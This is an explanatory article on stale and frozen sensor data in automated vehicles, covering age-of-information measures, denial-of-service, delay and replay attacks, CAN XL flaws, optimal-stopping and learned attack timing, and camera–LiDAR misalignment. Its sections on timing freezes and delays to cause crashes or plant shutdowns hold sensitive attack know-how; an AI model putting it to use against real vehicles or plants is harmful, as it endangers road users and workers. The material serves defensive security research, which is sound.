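# Frozen and delayed sensor data in automated driving: how denial-of-service attacks mislead prediction and decisions, and how freshness checks defend against them

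## How sensor data reaches a driving decision, and how it becomes stale

An automated vehicle's cameras, radar and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points) record its surroundings many times a second. Software uses these measurements to build a picture of the road, then to forecast what other road users will do, and finally to control the steering, motor and brakes. A denial-of-service attack on the sensor data stops or slows its delivery and doesn't have to change the measurements themselves.

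When new sensor data stops arriving, the driving software often keeps using the last measurement it received instead of stopping the vehicle. That measurement was correct when the sensor took it, but it becomes less accurate as the vehicle and everything around it move. Engineers call such data stale. Some staleness is normal even without an attack, because every measurement is already somewhat old by the time the software uses it to make a decision.

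### From the sensor to the brakes

Autoware is open-source driving software that runs on ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), a framework in which many small programs, called nodes, pass messages to one another. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) maps one configuration of Autoware from sensors to actuators. A LiDAR frame would travel through such a system roughly as follows.

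Cameras typically capture 30 to 60 frames a second and LiDAR 10 to 20, according to *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025). On the vehicle used for measurements in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025), the camera ran at 42 to 120 frames a second and the LiDAR at 10, with 115,200 points in each LiDAR frame. Each frame crosses the in-vehicle network to a computer, where a driver program packs it into a message, timestamps it and publishes it.

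The message then waits in a receive buffer until a node reads it, and the rules for storing and reading messages vary. In a two-slot buffer that He and Shi built, each new frame overwrites the older of the two stored frames, so a reader gets either the newest complete frame or the one before it, never a mixture. *Work-in-Progress* (2025), a short paper on Autoware's timing, reports that some Autoware nodes take every message in the queue at once, while others select a message by its timestamp instead of taking the oldest.

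Perception finds the cars, cyclists and pedestrians in the data and follows them from frame to frame. It also combines the LiDAR and camera data, which is called sensor fusion. In Yano and Azumi's configuration, a 100-millisecond timer drives these steps. Localization runs alongside them to work out the vehicle's own position, with a deadline of 20 milliseconds. Motion prediction forecasts where the other road users will be over the next few seconds, and planning chooses a path and a speed. Control then turns the plan into steering and braking commands on a 30-millisecond timer.

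A node on a timer runs whenever the timer fires, whether or not new data has arrived. If a LiDAR produces 10 frames a second and the controller runs every 30 milliseconds, about three commands in a row are based on the same frame, even without an attack. The system has to reuse the last measurement because its parts run at so many different rates.

Sensor data takes longer to reach the actuators than the individual timers indicate. The total delay from sensor input to actuator output is called the end-to-end latency, and *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025) stresses that it includes the time spent moving data between programs as well as computing. He and Shi measured the delay from perception to decision on a full-size vehicle running Autoware and found a mean of 522 milliseconds, 369 of them spent passing messages between nodes.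 Their replacement for the messaging reduced the mean to 290 milliseconds. At 40 miles an hour (17.9 metres a second), a vehicle covers a little over 9 metres in 522 milliseconds. These latencies come from one vehicle with one computer and would not apply to every car.

### Capture time, timestamp, arrival time and age

Every message has a capture time, when the sensor actually took the measurement; a timestamp, which is the time written on the message; and an arrival time, when the message reaches the receiver. The age of the data is the current time minus the capture time of the newest measurement in use.

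A sensor message's timestamp can be later than its capture time, though people easily confuse the two. The ROS 2 drivers in He and Shi's tests wrote the timestamp just before publishing the message, after the sensor had recorded the first pixel or point, so the data looked slightly newer than it was. A spinning LiDAR frame has no single capture time, since at 10 frames a second one sweep takes about a tenth of a second. These differences are small in normal operation, but Shahriar and colleagues treat timestamp and capture time as separate quantities because the software that pairs camera and LiDAR frames can use only the timestamps.

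The mathematics of age comes from communications research. Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, trace one of its origins to studies of safety messages between cars. They write the age at time t as

Δ(t) = t − u(t),

where u(t) is the timestamp of the freshest update received so far. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives the same formula but takes u(t) to be the time at which the source generated the update. With honest, accurate clocks the two definitions agree. Where they part, the time of generation is the one that matters for safety, because the pedestrian was where the sensor recorded her at the moment of capture, whatever the message header says.

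If a stream delivers 10 measurements a second, each with a delay of 50 milliseconds, a measurement is 50 milliseconds old when it arrives. The age of the latest measurement then grows in real time until the next one arrives 100 milliseconds later, when it drops from 150 milliseconds to 50. A graph of this age is a sawtooth with an average of 100 milliseconds. Yates and colleagues call the value just before each drop the peak age. It equals the delay of the previous update plus the gap between the two arrivals, which here is 50 + 100 = 150 milliseconds.

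Suppose the stream then freezes. When the next measurement is due, the data is 150 milliseconds old, as on every other cycle. If nothing arrives for another second, its age reaches 1.15 seconds. The formula for the peak gives the same figure, since the gap between arrivals has grown from 100 milliseconds to 1,100. For a vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle at 40 miles an hour, the uncorrected error in distance is normally between 0.9 and 2.7 metres, but after this freeze it is 20.6 metres. These figures include delay only up to the receive buffer, and perception and planning add more.

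How much harm old data does depends on how the thing it describes behaves. Yates and colleagues note that as data ages, the error of an estimate levels off for a stable linear system (one that settles back after a disturbance) but grows exponentially for an unstable one. On a road, a one-second-old position is still good for a parked van but nearly useless for a cyclist who has begun to swerve.

### Four ways for data to be old

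In the simplest case, new data stops arriving. The buffer stops changing and the data in it gets older. Any receiver with a clock can detect this by measuring the time since data last arrived.

Stale data is harder to detect when the old value is held or repeated, because messages keep arriving at the usual rate with the same measurement. This can happen inside a vehicle without anyone sending a false message. For example, a node that runs on a timer may lose its input but keep publishing results from the last frame it received. The next node then receives messages on time but with old content, and a check there that only measures the time since the last message will not detect the problem.

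Correct data can also arrive late. If the delay in the example rises from 50 to 550 milliseconds, the stream still delivers 10 measurements a second and objects still move smoothly, but the data is now between 550 and 650 milliseconds old, so the stream is stale but not frozen. If the timestamps are correct, a receiver can detect the delay by comparing them with its own clock. Congestion can cause the same delay without an attack. Yates and colleagues point out that a source that sends as fast as it can may build up a backlog, in which case sending less often makes the data at the receiver fresher. After a backlog, a node that reads the oldest message first has to work through every outdated frame, while one that skips to the newest recovers at once.

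The last possibility is old data with a new timestamp. Shahriar and colleagues describe an attacker inside the ROS 2 network who records genuine sensor messages and publishes them again later with current timestamps. Subtracting the timestamp from the current time then gives a small age even though the data is old. A programming mistake can have the same effect without any attack, if the program stamps the current time on a result computed from an old frame.

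### What a receiver can do with a gap

A receiver that has no new measurement can hold the last value, extrapolate from it with a model, or declare the input invalid.

Last-value hold, which means keeping the last value received, is the common choice in digital control and the default in much automotive software. The *Specification of Communication* (November 2025 release) from AUTOSAR, a partnership that standardises software for the control units in cars, lists three options for when a signal fails to arrive before its timeout. The receiving software can replace the value with an initial value, replace it with a chosen substitute, or keep the last one received. It keeps the last one if the developer configures nothing. If the developer sets no timeout either, the software does not monitor the signal, and the last value stays in place until a new one arrives. Replacing the value is not always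 safer, because a controller that mistakes an initial value of zero for a real speed or distance will act on it.

Extrapolation uses a motion model to estimate the current value from an old measurement. If the last frame showed a car 30 metres ahead, with the gap closing at 5 metres a second, then after 1.15 seconds a receiver that holds the last value still uses 30 metres, while one that assumes constant speeds estimates about 24. If the car ahead began to brake at 6 metres per second squared just after that frame, the true gap is closer to 20. Extrapolation removes more than half of the error, but it misses what changed after the data stopped, which is the part that matters most. Autoware Foundation's *autoware multi object tracker* describes an option that compensates for delay by extrapolating each object's state to the desired time. The option is off by default.

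Declaring the input invalid means the rest of the software must manage without the measurement. Autoware Foundation's *topic state monitor* documents a node that supports this choice. The node checks a stream ten times a second and reports a timeout in the vehicle's diagnostics once messages have stopped for longer than a set limit, 1.0 second by default. In the worked example, the last measurement was 50 milliseconds old on arrival, so with the default limit it would be 1.05 to 1.15 seconds old when the node reported the timeout. The node only reports the timeout, so another part of the software has to act on it.

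None of the three is right for every gap. Holding a value for 30 milliseconds is normal operation. Declaring a camera invalid after one lost frame would make the vehicle stop repeatedly, because computers and networks drop frames even without an attack.

### What each attack demands of the attacker

Four kinds of attack can leave a vehicle acting on wrong or outdated data, and the most useful way to compare them is by what they require of the attacker. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) compares attacks on control systems by how much the attacker knows about the system, how much of its data the attacker can read, and how much of it the attacker can disrupt. Denial of service requires little by these measures. The attacker must be able to disrupt a channel, but doesn't need to read its data or, in the basic form of the attack,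 know anything about the system. *Cyber-Physical Security of Vehicles* (Shaaban, Fourati and colleagues, 2024) makes the same basic distinctions for cars. Denial of service blocks measurements, replay substitutes recorded ones, and false data injection adds false values to the true ones.

Delay is hard to place in this scheme, and some authors classify it as replay. *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (Stoll, Pottkamp and colleagues, 2026) is about electricity meters, but it separates the classes in a way that also applies to vehicles, by how many times the receiver gets the message. The receiver never gets it under denial of service, gets it exactly once under delay, and gets it more than once under replay. An attacker can delay messages without reading or altering their content, as long as they can tell which ones matter and hold them back. Encryption is therefore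 a weaker defence than it may seem. TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, rejects a second copy of a message but sets no limit on how late the first may arrive.

| Attack | What the receiver gets | Access to messages | Knowledge of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Nothing, or too little too late | Ability to stop or slow delivery | None in the basic form |
| Delay | Each genuine message once, late | Ability to hold messages and release them | Enough to recognise the relevant messages |
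| Replay | Recorded genuine messages in place of current ones | Ability to record, and to have old messages accepted as new | None for the data itself |
| False data injection | Values of the attacker's choosing | Ability to have altered content accepted | Limited for a constant bias, complete for a fully covert attack |

In a moving vehicle, there is no sharp line between denial of service and delay. A frame that arrives after the braking decision is as useless to that decision as one that never arrives, and denial of service in the broad sense includes slowing a service as well as stopping it.

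Denial of service is also less distinct from false data injection than the table suggests. Teixeira and colleagues write an injected measurement as the true value y plus an error b that the attacker adds. To describe denial of service with the same equation, they assume that the receiver holds the last value to get through, y_last, and set b = −(y − y_last). The true value cancels out, and the controller works with y_last. Blocking a channel therefore has the same effect on the controller as injecting a false value, except that the value must be one the sensor really measured. The attacker can still choose when to block the channel, as Krotofil, Cárdenas and colleagues (2014) observed of industrial controllers in *CPS*.

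## How a sensor stream is frozen, and why the moment matters

A sensor stream can stall anywhere between the sensor and the program that uses its data, even without an attacker. The receiver may then get nothing, an empty frame, or the same frame again and again, depending on where the stream stalled and the design of the parts after that point.

### Inside the sensor

Cameras, LiDARs and radars use their own electronics to turn raw signals into frames before anything reaches the vehicle's network. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the faults of these outward-looking sensors by cause, including several that stop or delay data. Ageing timing circuits in a LiDAR can drop frames or halt its output. Vibration can loosen a connector. The software that transmits the frames can crash, and the sensor then sends no data until a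 restart. A radar whose processor falls behind keeps sending, but its list of detected objects is out of date.

The catalogue comes with a toolkit of 94 software routines that add faults to recorded sensor data: 41 for cameras, 27 for LiDAR and 26 for radar. To imitate a silent failure, the toolkit repeats the last healthy frame for a camera, and produces an empty point cloud or a frame of zeros for a LiDAR or radar. Separate routines freeze the LiDAR and radar on their last healthy frame, to represent failing LiDAR electronics and late radar processing. Another routine delays the data by 1, 2, 4 or 8 frames, which is 0.1 to 0.8 seconds for a camera or LiDAR running at 10 frames a second and 0.25 to 2 seconds for a radar running at four.

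When a sensor fails, the receiver can detect an empty frame much more easily than a repeated one. An empty point cloud lacks even the road surface, so counting the points would expose it. A repeated camera frame is a normal picture of a road, so the receiver can't detect the failure from that frame alone.

These behaviours are modelling choices, and a real camera may stop sending images where the toolkit repeats a frame. Possenti and colleagues did not calibrate the severity of their faults against damaged sensors, and they advise treating the results as evidence of a system's sensitivity, not as safety figures. A catalogue of possible faults also doesn't show how often sensors freeze on the road.

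### On the in-vehicle network

Many vehicles use a controller area network (CAN) to carry short messages between the computers for sensors, brakes and steering. The original version cannot carry all the data newer vehicles produce, so the industry has developed a faster successor, CAN XL. Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) reports seven previously unknown flaws in CAN XL. CAN XL's core rules for sending messages and handling errors also retain every known security weakness of the older versions.

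An attacker who already controls one computer on the network could use the flaws to take other computers offline or disrupt communication. Both are problems of availability, or whether data arrives at all. The attacker could also intercept or change messages, or send different information to different systems, which are problems of secrecy and integrity.

When an attack takes a sensor's computer offline, the other computers stop receiving its messages. They still have the last one in memory and, under the AUTOSAR default described earlier, keep using it. If the rest of the network is working normally, one input freezes while all the others keep changing.

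The researchers confirmed the flaws in commercial CAN XL hardware and demonstrated attacks on a test bench that mimics a vehicle network. Few production vehicles use CAN XL yet, and the flaws don't give an outsider a way into a vehicle. They do help an attacker who already has access, because several of the attacks were faster and harder to detect than similar ones on classic CAN. Georgia Tech's researchers have proposed changes to the standard, and one manufacturer has released a fix for its device.

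They also recommend message authentication, which lets a receiver reject forged messages. It does much less against an interruption, because it cannot restore missing messages, and it may push attackers towards interruption. Krotofil and colleagues assume an attacker who lacks the key to an integrity-protected channel and therefore blocks readings instead of forging them. They add that some intruders can use network equipment to disturb traffic that they cannot fully read or alter.

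### In an overloaded computer

Too much network traffic can also make a computer fall behind. Stübler, Amodei and colleagues (2024), in *An Investigation of Denial of Service Attacks on Autonomous Driving Software*, measured this with an ICMP flood. ICMP is a network protocol for diagnostics and error reports, and a flood sends so many of these small messages that the target has little capacity left for other work. The experiments are two years old and used modest hardware, but they show how differently two parts of the same vehicle can respond.

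One experiment flooded a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, while it ran a motion controller of the kind that steers and brakes an automated vehicle. Over 50,000 control steps, the median computing time was about 7 milliseconds without the flood and only slightly more with it, while the longest rose from about 13 milliseconds to 17. The controller was meant to run 55 times a second, which allows about 18 milliseconds per step, so even the slowest step under attack finished in time.

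The other target was a commercial satellite positioning receiver that used real-time kinematic positioning (GNSS-RTK), which reaches centimetre accuracy by combining satellite signals with corrections from a fixed reference station nearby. The receiver normally produces 55 to 65 positions a second. The rate fell to about 27 a second when one laptop flooded it, and to about three a second with two laptops. The longest gaps between positions lasted seconds.

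Stübler and colleagues also determined whether the missing positions were late or lost. Each position carries two timestamps, one for when the satellite signal arrived and one from the device's own clock just before it sent the result. If the flood had slowed the processing by varying amounts, the gap between them would have fluctuated more than usual. It varied by about 0.1 seconds with or without the flood, so the device was dropping samples rather than sending them late. The researchers suspect that its operating system could not keep up with input and output, while the processor had capacity to spare.

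Dropping old samples makes sense for a control system, which needs the newest position more than a complete history, but it leaves the receiving software with nothing new for seconds at a time. The positions that got through were plausible, and because the antennas stood still during the tests, holding the last one would have caused no error. On a vehicle moving at 40 miles an hour, a held position falls about 18 metres further behind every second, unless the software estimates the vehicle's motion from other sensors.

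GNSS-RTK data can also go stale more slowly. If the link to the reference station fails, the receiver keeps applying old corrections, and its positions gradually lose accuracy while still arriving on time.

In the driving-software experiment, a simulated vehicle supplied the controller's inputs in software, so the flood had no real sensor stream to interrupt. The experiment tested whether the computer could still calculate, not whether fresh data could still reach it, so the two results don't show that driving software withstands floods while positioning devices fail. The attacking laptops also had direct access to a local network. Stübler and colleagues note that a flood of this size from the internet would take a large coordinated group of machines, and that firewalls can reduce the risk. Floods can also hit roadside radio units, and a scene with too much to process can slow the perception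 software without any extra network traffic.

### In the receiver and on the screen

A receiver's design can hide the loss of sensor data. Krotofil and colleagues describe tests of industrial control equipment at Idaho National Laboratory and other facilities, where stale data could remain in a system indefinitely. Many industrial sensors report only when their value has changed significantly, so silence is normal. The most common finding was that the system never reported a sensor as offline if its network connection stayed open, even when the connection carried no data. Some controllers also restarted their timers when they requested a value, on the assumption that a reply would come. In both cases the equipment checked that the connection existed but didn't check that new data had arrived.

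Ford recalled 1,075,299 vehicles in the United States in 2025 over a much more familiar kind of freeze, in the rear-view camera image, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-315* (2025), a filing with the country's road safety regulator. The Independent reported that a software error could make the image lag, freeze or fail to appear while the vehicle was reversing. Torque News, drawing on the recall filing, reported that the centre screen might freeze, turn black and then restart. A July version of the filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V315* (2025), lists affected Ford Rangers by their version of SYNC4, Ford's software for the centre screen.

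According to CBS News, the regulator warned that a frozen image can give "a false representation of where the vehicle is relative to its surroundings". A driver may mistake a frozen image for a live one, whereas a black screen prompts them to turn round and look. Even at walking pace, a reversing car moves more than a metre every second while the image stays the same. Ford knew of one minor crash and no injuries. The filing's estimate that all the recalled vehicles had the defect means that they all contained the faulty software, not that every screen had frozen.

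The recall concerned a display for human drivers, not an automated driving system. But it shows that the kind of freeze in Possenti and colleagues' toolkit also happens outside the laboratory, and that it can be caused by software between a working camera and the person or program using its images.

### Why the same freeze can be harmless or dangerous

Suppose a vehicle is following a car 30 metres ahead at the same steady speed, and its distance measurement freezes at 30 metres for two seconds. If both keep their speed, the frozen value is still correct at the end. If the car ahead starts braking at 6 metres per second squared just as the same freeze begins, and the follower keeps its speed, the true gap is 27 metres after one second and 18 after two.

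This is one reason an attack that succeeds against a component may not affect the vehicle. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones, and stress that an error causes harm only if it survives sensor fusion and the later software and changes how the vehicle moves. Their survey covers attacks on sensors and leaves out network attacks on connected vehicles, but the same condition applies to an interruption, and is harder for the attacker to meet because the frozen value must be one the sensor really measured.

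Krotofil and colleagues analyse an attacker who controls only when the freeze starts and how long it lasts. The controller keeps pushing the real quantity up if the frozen reading is below its target, and down if the reading is above it. The further the frozen reading is from the target, the harder the controller pushes in the wrong direction. An attacker who wants to do damage before anyone notices the interruption therefore aims to freeze the signal at a high peak or a deep trough.

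An attacker cannot tell, when a peak occurs, whether it will be the highest. Striking now gives up any better opportunity later, while waiting risks never seeing a peak as high again. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem.

### The mathematics of waiting

The best-known version is the secretary problem. An employer interviews n candidates in random order, can rank each against those seen so far, and must accept or reject each one immediately. The employer succeeds only by hiring the best of all n. In Krotofil and colleagues' version, the candidates are successive sensor readings.

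The optimal rule is to let a certain number r of candidates pass, remember the best of them, and then take the first later one that beats it. The overall best is equally likely to be in any position, so it is in position k with probability 1/n. The rule reaches and takes it there only if the best of the k − 1 earlier candidates was among the first r, which has probability r/(k − 1). Adding this up over all positions after r gives

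P(r) = (r/n) × [1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/(n − 1)] ≈ (r/n) ln(n/r).

This is largest when r = n/e, where e ≈ 2.718. The employer should therefore let about 37% of the candidates pass, and will then hire the best one with probability 1/e, also about 37%.

Watching for more than a third of the available time is a long wait for an attacker, who risks discovery throughout. Krotofil and colleagues draw on a later result that shortens the wait when the readings satisfy a hazard-rate condition. Given that a reading is at least y, the likelihood that it equals y must not fall as y rises. Roughly, extreme values must become rare fast enough for a short sample to indicate what a high reading looks like. The normal, uniform and exponential distributions all meet this condition. For n readings, the learning phase then falls from n/e to n/log(n), with a similar probability of success. With 1,000 readings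 and the natural logarithm, it falls from 368 readings to 145.

### What timing changed in a simulated chemical plant

Krotofil and colleagues tested these rules on the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation based on a real chemical plant. They froze one sensor at a time and measured how long the plant stayed within its safety limits before it had to shut down. Most results are averages over 50 runs. For comparison, they also found the best moment in each run in hindsight, which no real attacker could do.

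Even with perfect timing, the effect of a freeze depended heavily on the sensor. Freezing the reactor temperature at its highest reading led to a shutdown in 39 minutes. Freezing one of the feed rates at its lowest reading led to a shutdown in only five runs, and took more than 22 hours. For two of the sensors, no freeze made the plant unsafe.

The reactor pressure is the clearest example of why the moment matters. When the attack froze the pressure signal at a low reading, the controller raised the real pressure towards its limit, and the plant shut down after about 8.6 hours. Freezing the signal at a high reading made the controller lower the real pressure instead, so the plant stayed safe.

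The researchers compared the two learning phases with a simpler outlier test, which picks the first reading that is more than two standard deviations from the average.

| Rule | Average error in picking the most extreme reading | Average wait before the attack | Runs in which no reading qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning phase of n/e | 13.8% | 27.2 hours | 37.8% |
| Learning phase of n/log(n) | 31.3% | 9.6 hours | 3.4% |
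| Outlier test | 36.9% | 21.0 hours | 3.9% |

The classic rule finds the most extreme readings but selects nothing in more than a third of the runs. Theory predicts this, because the highest reading falls in the learning phase with probability 1/e, and no later reading can then exceed it. The shorter learning phase nearly always leads to an attack, and much sooner, but freezes a less extreme reading. For one flow out of the plant, the time to shutdown was 1.33 hours when the moment was chosen with hindsight, 2.36 with the classic rule, 3.10 with the shorter learning phase and 7.14 with the outlier test. The operators therefore had more than five times as long to respond to the worst-timed attack as to the best-timed one.

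The moment mattered less when the plant ran steadily. The readings varied so little that every rule came close to the best available value, but that value was not very extreme. Some attacks that had worked during a disturbance could no longer make the plant unsafe, and others took more than twice as long to do so.

Only part of this carries over to a car. The secretary problem assumes that candidates come in random order, while real sensor readings rise and fall in trends. Krotofil and colleagues found that waiting for a peak to pass helped on smooth signals and did badly on noisy ones. The secretary problem also assumes that only the best moment counts, but an attacker on the road needs only a moment that is bad enough. And an attacker can learn from days of similar fluctuations in a plant, whereas a dangerous situation on the road may last a few seconds and be visible to anyone watching.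 The dependence on the state of the system does carry over. In the plant, a freeze that did little during steady operation could have a large effect during a disturbance.

Defenders can also use the shutdown times to see which sensors most need protection and how quickly someone has to react when one of them stops sending data.

### Attackers that learn when to interrupt

More recent work replaces the fixed stopping rule with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, trained such an attacker on three simulated systems, none of them a car: a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright, a pole balanced on a moving cart, and a drone that moves in a vertical plane. The attack freezes the commands sent to the motors rather than the sensor readings, a case that Krotofil, Cárdenas and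 colleagues (2014) had also considered in *Vulnerabilities of cyber-physical systems to stale data*. Whether commands or sensor readings freeze, the system stops reacting to what is happening.

The learned attacker was compared with two simpler ones. A periodic attacker interrupted the commands in regular bursts, regardless of the system's state. A greedy attacker predicted one step ahead and, whenever the system was about to become less stable, interrupted the commands for as long as it was allowed. The table gives the average total interruption, in seconds, in the runs that ended in failure. All these runs used a conventional controller that updates at every time step.

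| Simulated system | Periodic | Greedy | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.40 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Pole on a cart | No failures | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Planar drone | 1.99 | 2.07 | 0.76 |

The learned attacker caused a failure in every run. The greedy attacker caused one in 87% of runs on the pendulum, 95% on the cart and 58% on the drone. The periodic attacker caused one in only 3% of runs on the pendulum.

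On the pendulum and the cart, the learning attacker started at once and kept going, much like the greedy one, but was more reliable. It could exploit timing only on the drone, probably because the drone can fail in three ways, by tilting too far, drifting too far sideways or drifting too far vertically.

Haroon and colleagues also tested controllers that reduce communication by setting their own intervals between updates. In one run on the cart, the learned attacker waited about 0.24 seconds while the pole drifted, then interrupted once, and the pole fell at 0.56 seconds. The greedy attacker took 0.64 seconds to make the pole fall, and the periodic one took 1.32. Against two of these controllers on the drone, however, the periodic attacker needed only about half as much interruption as the learned one, because its timing happened to match the controller's updates.

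The same paper derives a minimum length for a harmful interruption. Let V measure how far the system is from balance, V₀ its value when the interruption starts, and V_crit the value at which the system fails. If the distance from balance can grow by at most a factor G in one time step, V can grow by at most G², because it is the square of that distance. After N interrupted steps V is at most V₀G²ᴺ, so a failure requires

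N ≥ ln(V_crit/V₀) / (2 ln G).

For the pendulum, G is 1.22 and ln(V_crit/V₀) is 3.29 at a typical start. The formula gives 8.3, which rounds up to a minimum of nine steps, or 0.45 seconds. In the simulation, an uninterrupted block had to last 30 steps before 95% of the runs failed. The bound comes from a simplified, linear model of the system and is loose but conservative.

The moment affects the result through V₀. If the pendulum is already further from balance, so that V₀ is four times as large, the minimum drops from nine steps to five. A designer working out how long an interruption a system can tolerate therefore has to consider its worst normal state rather than its average one.

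Xiong and Chang (2026), in *STA*, apply learned attack timing to driving, though only in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their attacker delays data instead of stopping it. At each step, it can replace either the camera image or the numerical inputs, such as speed and planned route, with data from ten steps earlier. It can do this up to 30 times in a run of at most 50 steps. They measured collisions in dense traffic rather than time to failure.

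The attack targeted three driving policies trained by reinforcement learning (PPO, SAC and DARRL) and one built on a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a collision. The "learned image noise" column gives results for an attacker that also learned when to strike but altered the camera image instead of delaying it.

| Driving policy | No attack | Random delays to one input | Random delays to both inputs | Learned image noise | Learned delays |
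|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.8 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 16.8 | 35.6 |
| SAC | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 16.8 | 18.2 |
| DARRL | 2.8 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 32.2 | 18.6 |
| Vision-language | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 62.0 |

Randomly timed delays to a single input barely changed the collision rate. For two of the policies the rate was lower than without an attack, but with 250 runs per figure, such small differences could be chance. Learned delays raised the rate for every policy. Against PPO they needed about 24 interventions per run, while the other attackers used 28.9 to 29.5. Image noise was more dangerous than delays against DARRL, so a policy's vulnerability to one kind of disturbance does not reliably predict its vulnerability to the other.

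The figures don't isolate the effect of timing, because the learned attacker chose which input to delay as well as when. Its interventions also weren't rare, since 24 of them cover about half of the longest possible run. The striking result for the vision-language policy comes from only one such policy in one simulated town.

Xiong and Chang also let their attacker see the driving policy's inputs and the action the policy would have taken, but not its internal workings. Krotofil and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker can read the signal before freezing it. Blocking a channel blindly requires no such access, so a well-timed attack loses some of the simplicity that makes denial of service attractive. The attacker's information does not have to be precise, though. On the simulated drone, Haroon and colleagues' attacker still caused a failure in every run when it had only noisy measurements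 or could see the drone's position but not its speed.

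## What one old stream does to perception

A perception model that combines camera images with LiDAR points needs both to come from the same moment. If one stream falls behind, the model receives a current image with an outdated point cloud, or the reverse.

### How software pairs camera and LiDAR frames

Cameras and LiDARs run at different rates, so the fusion program first has to decide which frames belong together. Shahriar and colleagues describe a widely used method, which ROS 2 provides as a ready-made component. The program keeps a short queue of recent messages from each sensor. For a camera message with timestamp t_C, it finds the LiDAR message with the closest timestamp, t_L, and accepts the pair if

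|t_C − t_L| ≤ τ,

where τ is a fixed tolerance, typically 0.1 seconds in the researchers' own test network. The program then removes both messages from their queues and passes them to the perception model.

This rule does not use the content of the frames. The reported misalignment is the difference between the timestamps, |t_C − t_L|, and the true misalignment is the difference between the capture times, |u_C − u_L|. Suppose a camera frame has a capture time and timestamp of 1.00 seconds, and a LiDAR frame captured at 0.48 seconds has a timestamp of 0.98 seconds. The reported misalignment is 0.02 seconds, well within the tolerance, but the true misalignment is 0.52 seconds.

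If the timestamps are correct, the rule gives some protection against a frozen stream. When the LiDAR stops, the time gap between its last frame and each new camera frame grows, and the program soon stops pairing them. Perception then produces no new fused output, though the next program may keep using the last object list it received.

This protection can still let old data through. A program earlier in the chain may repeat the last LiDAR frame with a new timestamp. Both streams may also be late by the same amount, which the rule doesn't detect because it limits the difference between their timestamps, not the age of either frame. A LiDAR running at 10 frames a second produces a frame every 0.1 seconds, so with a tolerance of 0.1 seconds, a point cloud one frame late can pass even if its timestamp is correct.

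### One late frame

Shahriar and colleagues measured the effect of such mismatches in a study of an attack they call DejaVu. They used three existing models without retraining them. MVXNet detects objects in KITTI, a dataset of drives recorded at 10 frames a second. BEVFusion detects objects in nuScenes, a larger dataset from Boston and Singapore, after converting both sensors' data into a shared view from above. MMF-JDT tracks cars from frame to frame in KITTI.

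The researchers delayed the camera, the LiDAR or both by up to five frames. The delay was constant in some tests and varied at random in others. They scored detection by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model misses objects or reports objects that aren't there. The table gives the results for cars.

| Detection model | Delay | Score without delay | Score with delay |
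|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet | LiDAR, one frame | 84.1 | 9.7 |
| BEVFusion | Camera, one frame | 88.8 | About 82 |
| BEVFusion | LiDAR, one frame | 88.8 | 30.5 |
| BEVFusion | Both, one frame | 88.8 | 9.6 |

For tracking, the main score was multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA):

MOTA = 1 − (missed objects + false objects + identity switches) / true objects.

An identity switch occurs when the tracker assigns a new identity to a car it is already following, or confuses that car with another. The camera mattered most for tracking, and delaying its data by three frames cut multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA) by 73%.

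Detection and tracking need different information. A detector has to place a box in three-dimensional space. LiDAR measures distance directly, while a camera image gives only indirect clues to it, so a model trained on synchronised data learns to take an object's position mainly from the point cloud. A tracker has to recognise the same car in successive frames. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that the texture in camera images helps more with this than sparse LiDAR points do, and that tracking doesn't need boxes as precise as detection does. Their explanation fits the results, but they tested only one tracker.

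### When both sensors are equally late

Delaying both sensors by the same five frames reduced MOTA by 1.4%, while delaying them randomly reduced it by 60.5%. With equal, constant delays, the image and the point cloud still match, and cars still appear to move smoothly from one frame to the next. With random delays, the image and the point cloud no longer match and frames can arrive out of order, so a car can appear to jump forwards and backwards.

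By contrast, BEVFusion's score fell to 9.6 with both sensors one frame late, well below the 30.5 it reached with only the LiDAR late. Shahriar and colleagues call this a compounding effect, but a simpler explanation is that the model's boxes are one frame out of date and are scored against the objects' current positions. Two equally late frames still match each other, like the pairs in the training data, so the model should find objects about as well as before. When only the LiDAR is late, the current image can still correct some of the boxes.

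If the tracking score also used current positions, an equal delay of half a second should have reduced it by far more than 1.4%. The score more likely measures how well the tracker links each car across frames, which an equal delay doesn't disturb. The small drop doesn't show that a vehicle could safely act on those tracks, because the position of every moving car would be half a second out of date.

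Whether an equal delay across all sensors counts as misalignment depends on the definition. *Sync or Sink?* (Kuhse, Holscher and colleagues, 2024) proposes three definitions of a fusion program's robustness to timing errors. The first uses a reference moment t*. A program is robust if using any samples taken within Δ of t*, instead of samples all taken at t*, changes its output by no more than ε. The other two definitions use only the period between the oldest and newest samples. The strong version requires the output to be close to the correct output for every moment in that period, while the weak version requires this for at least one moment.

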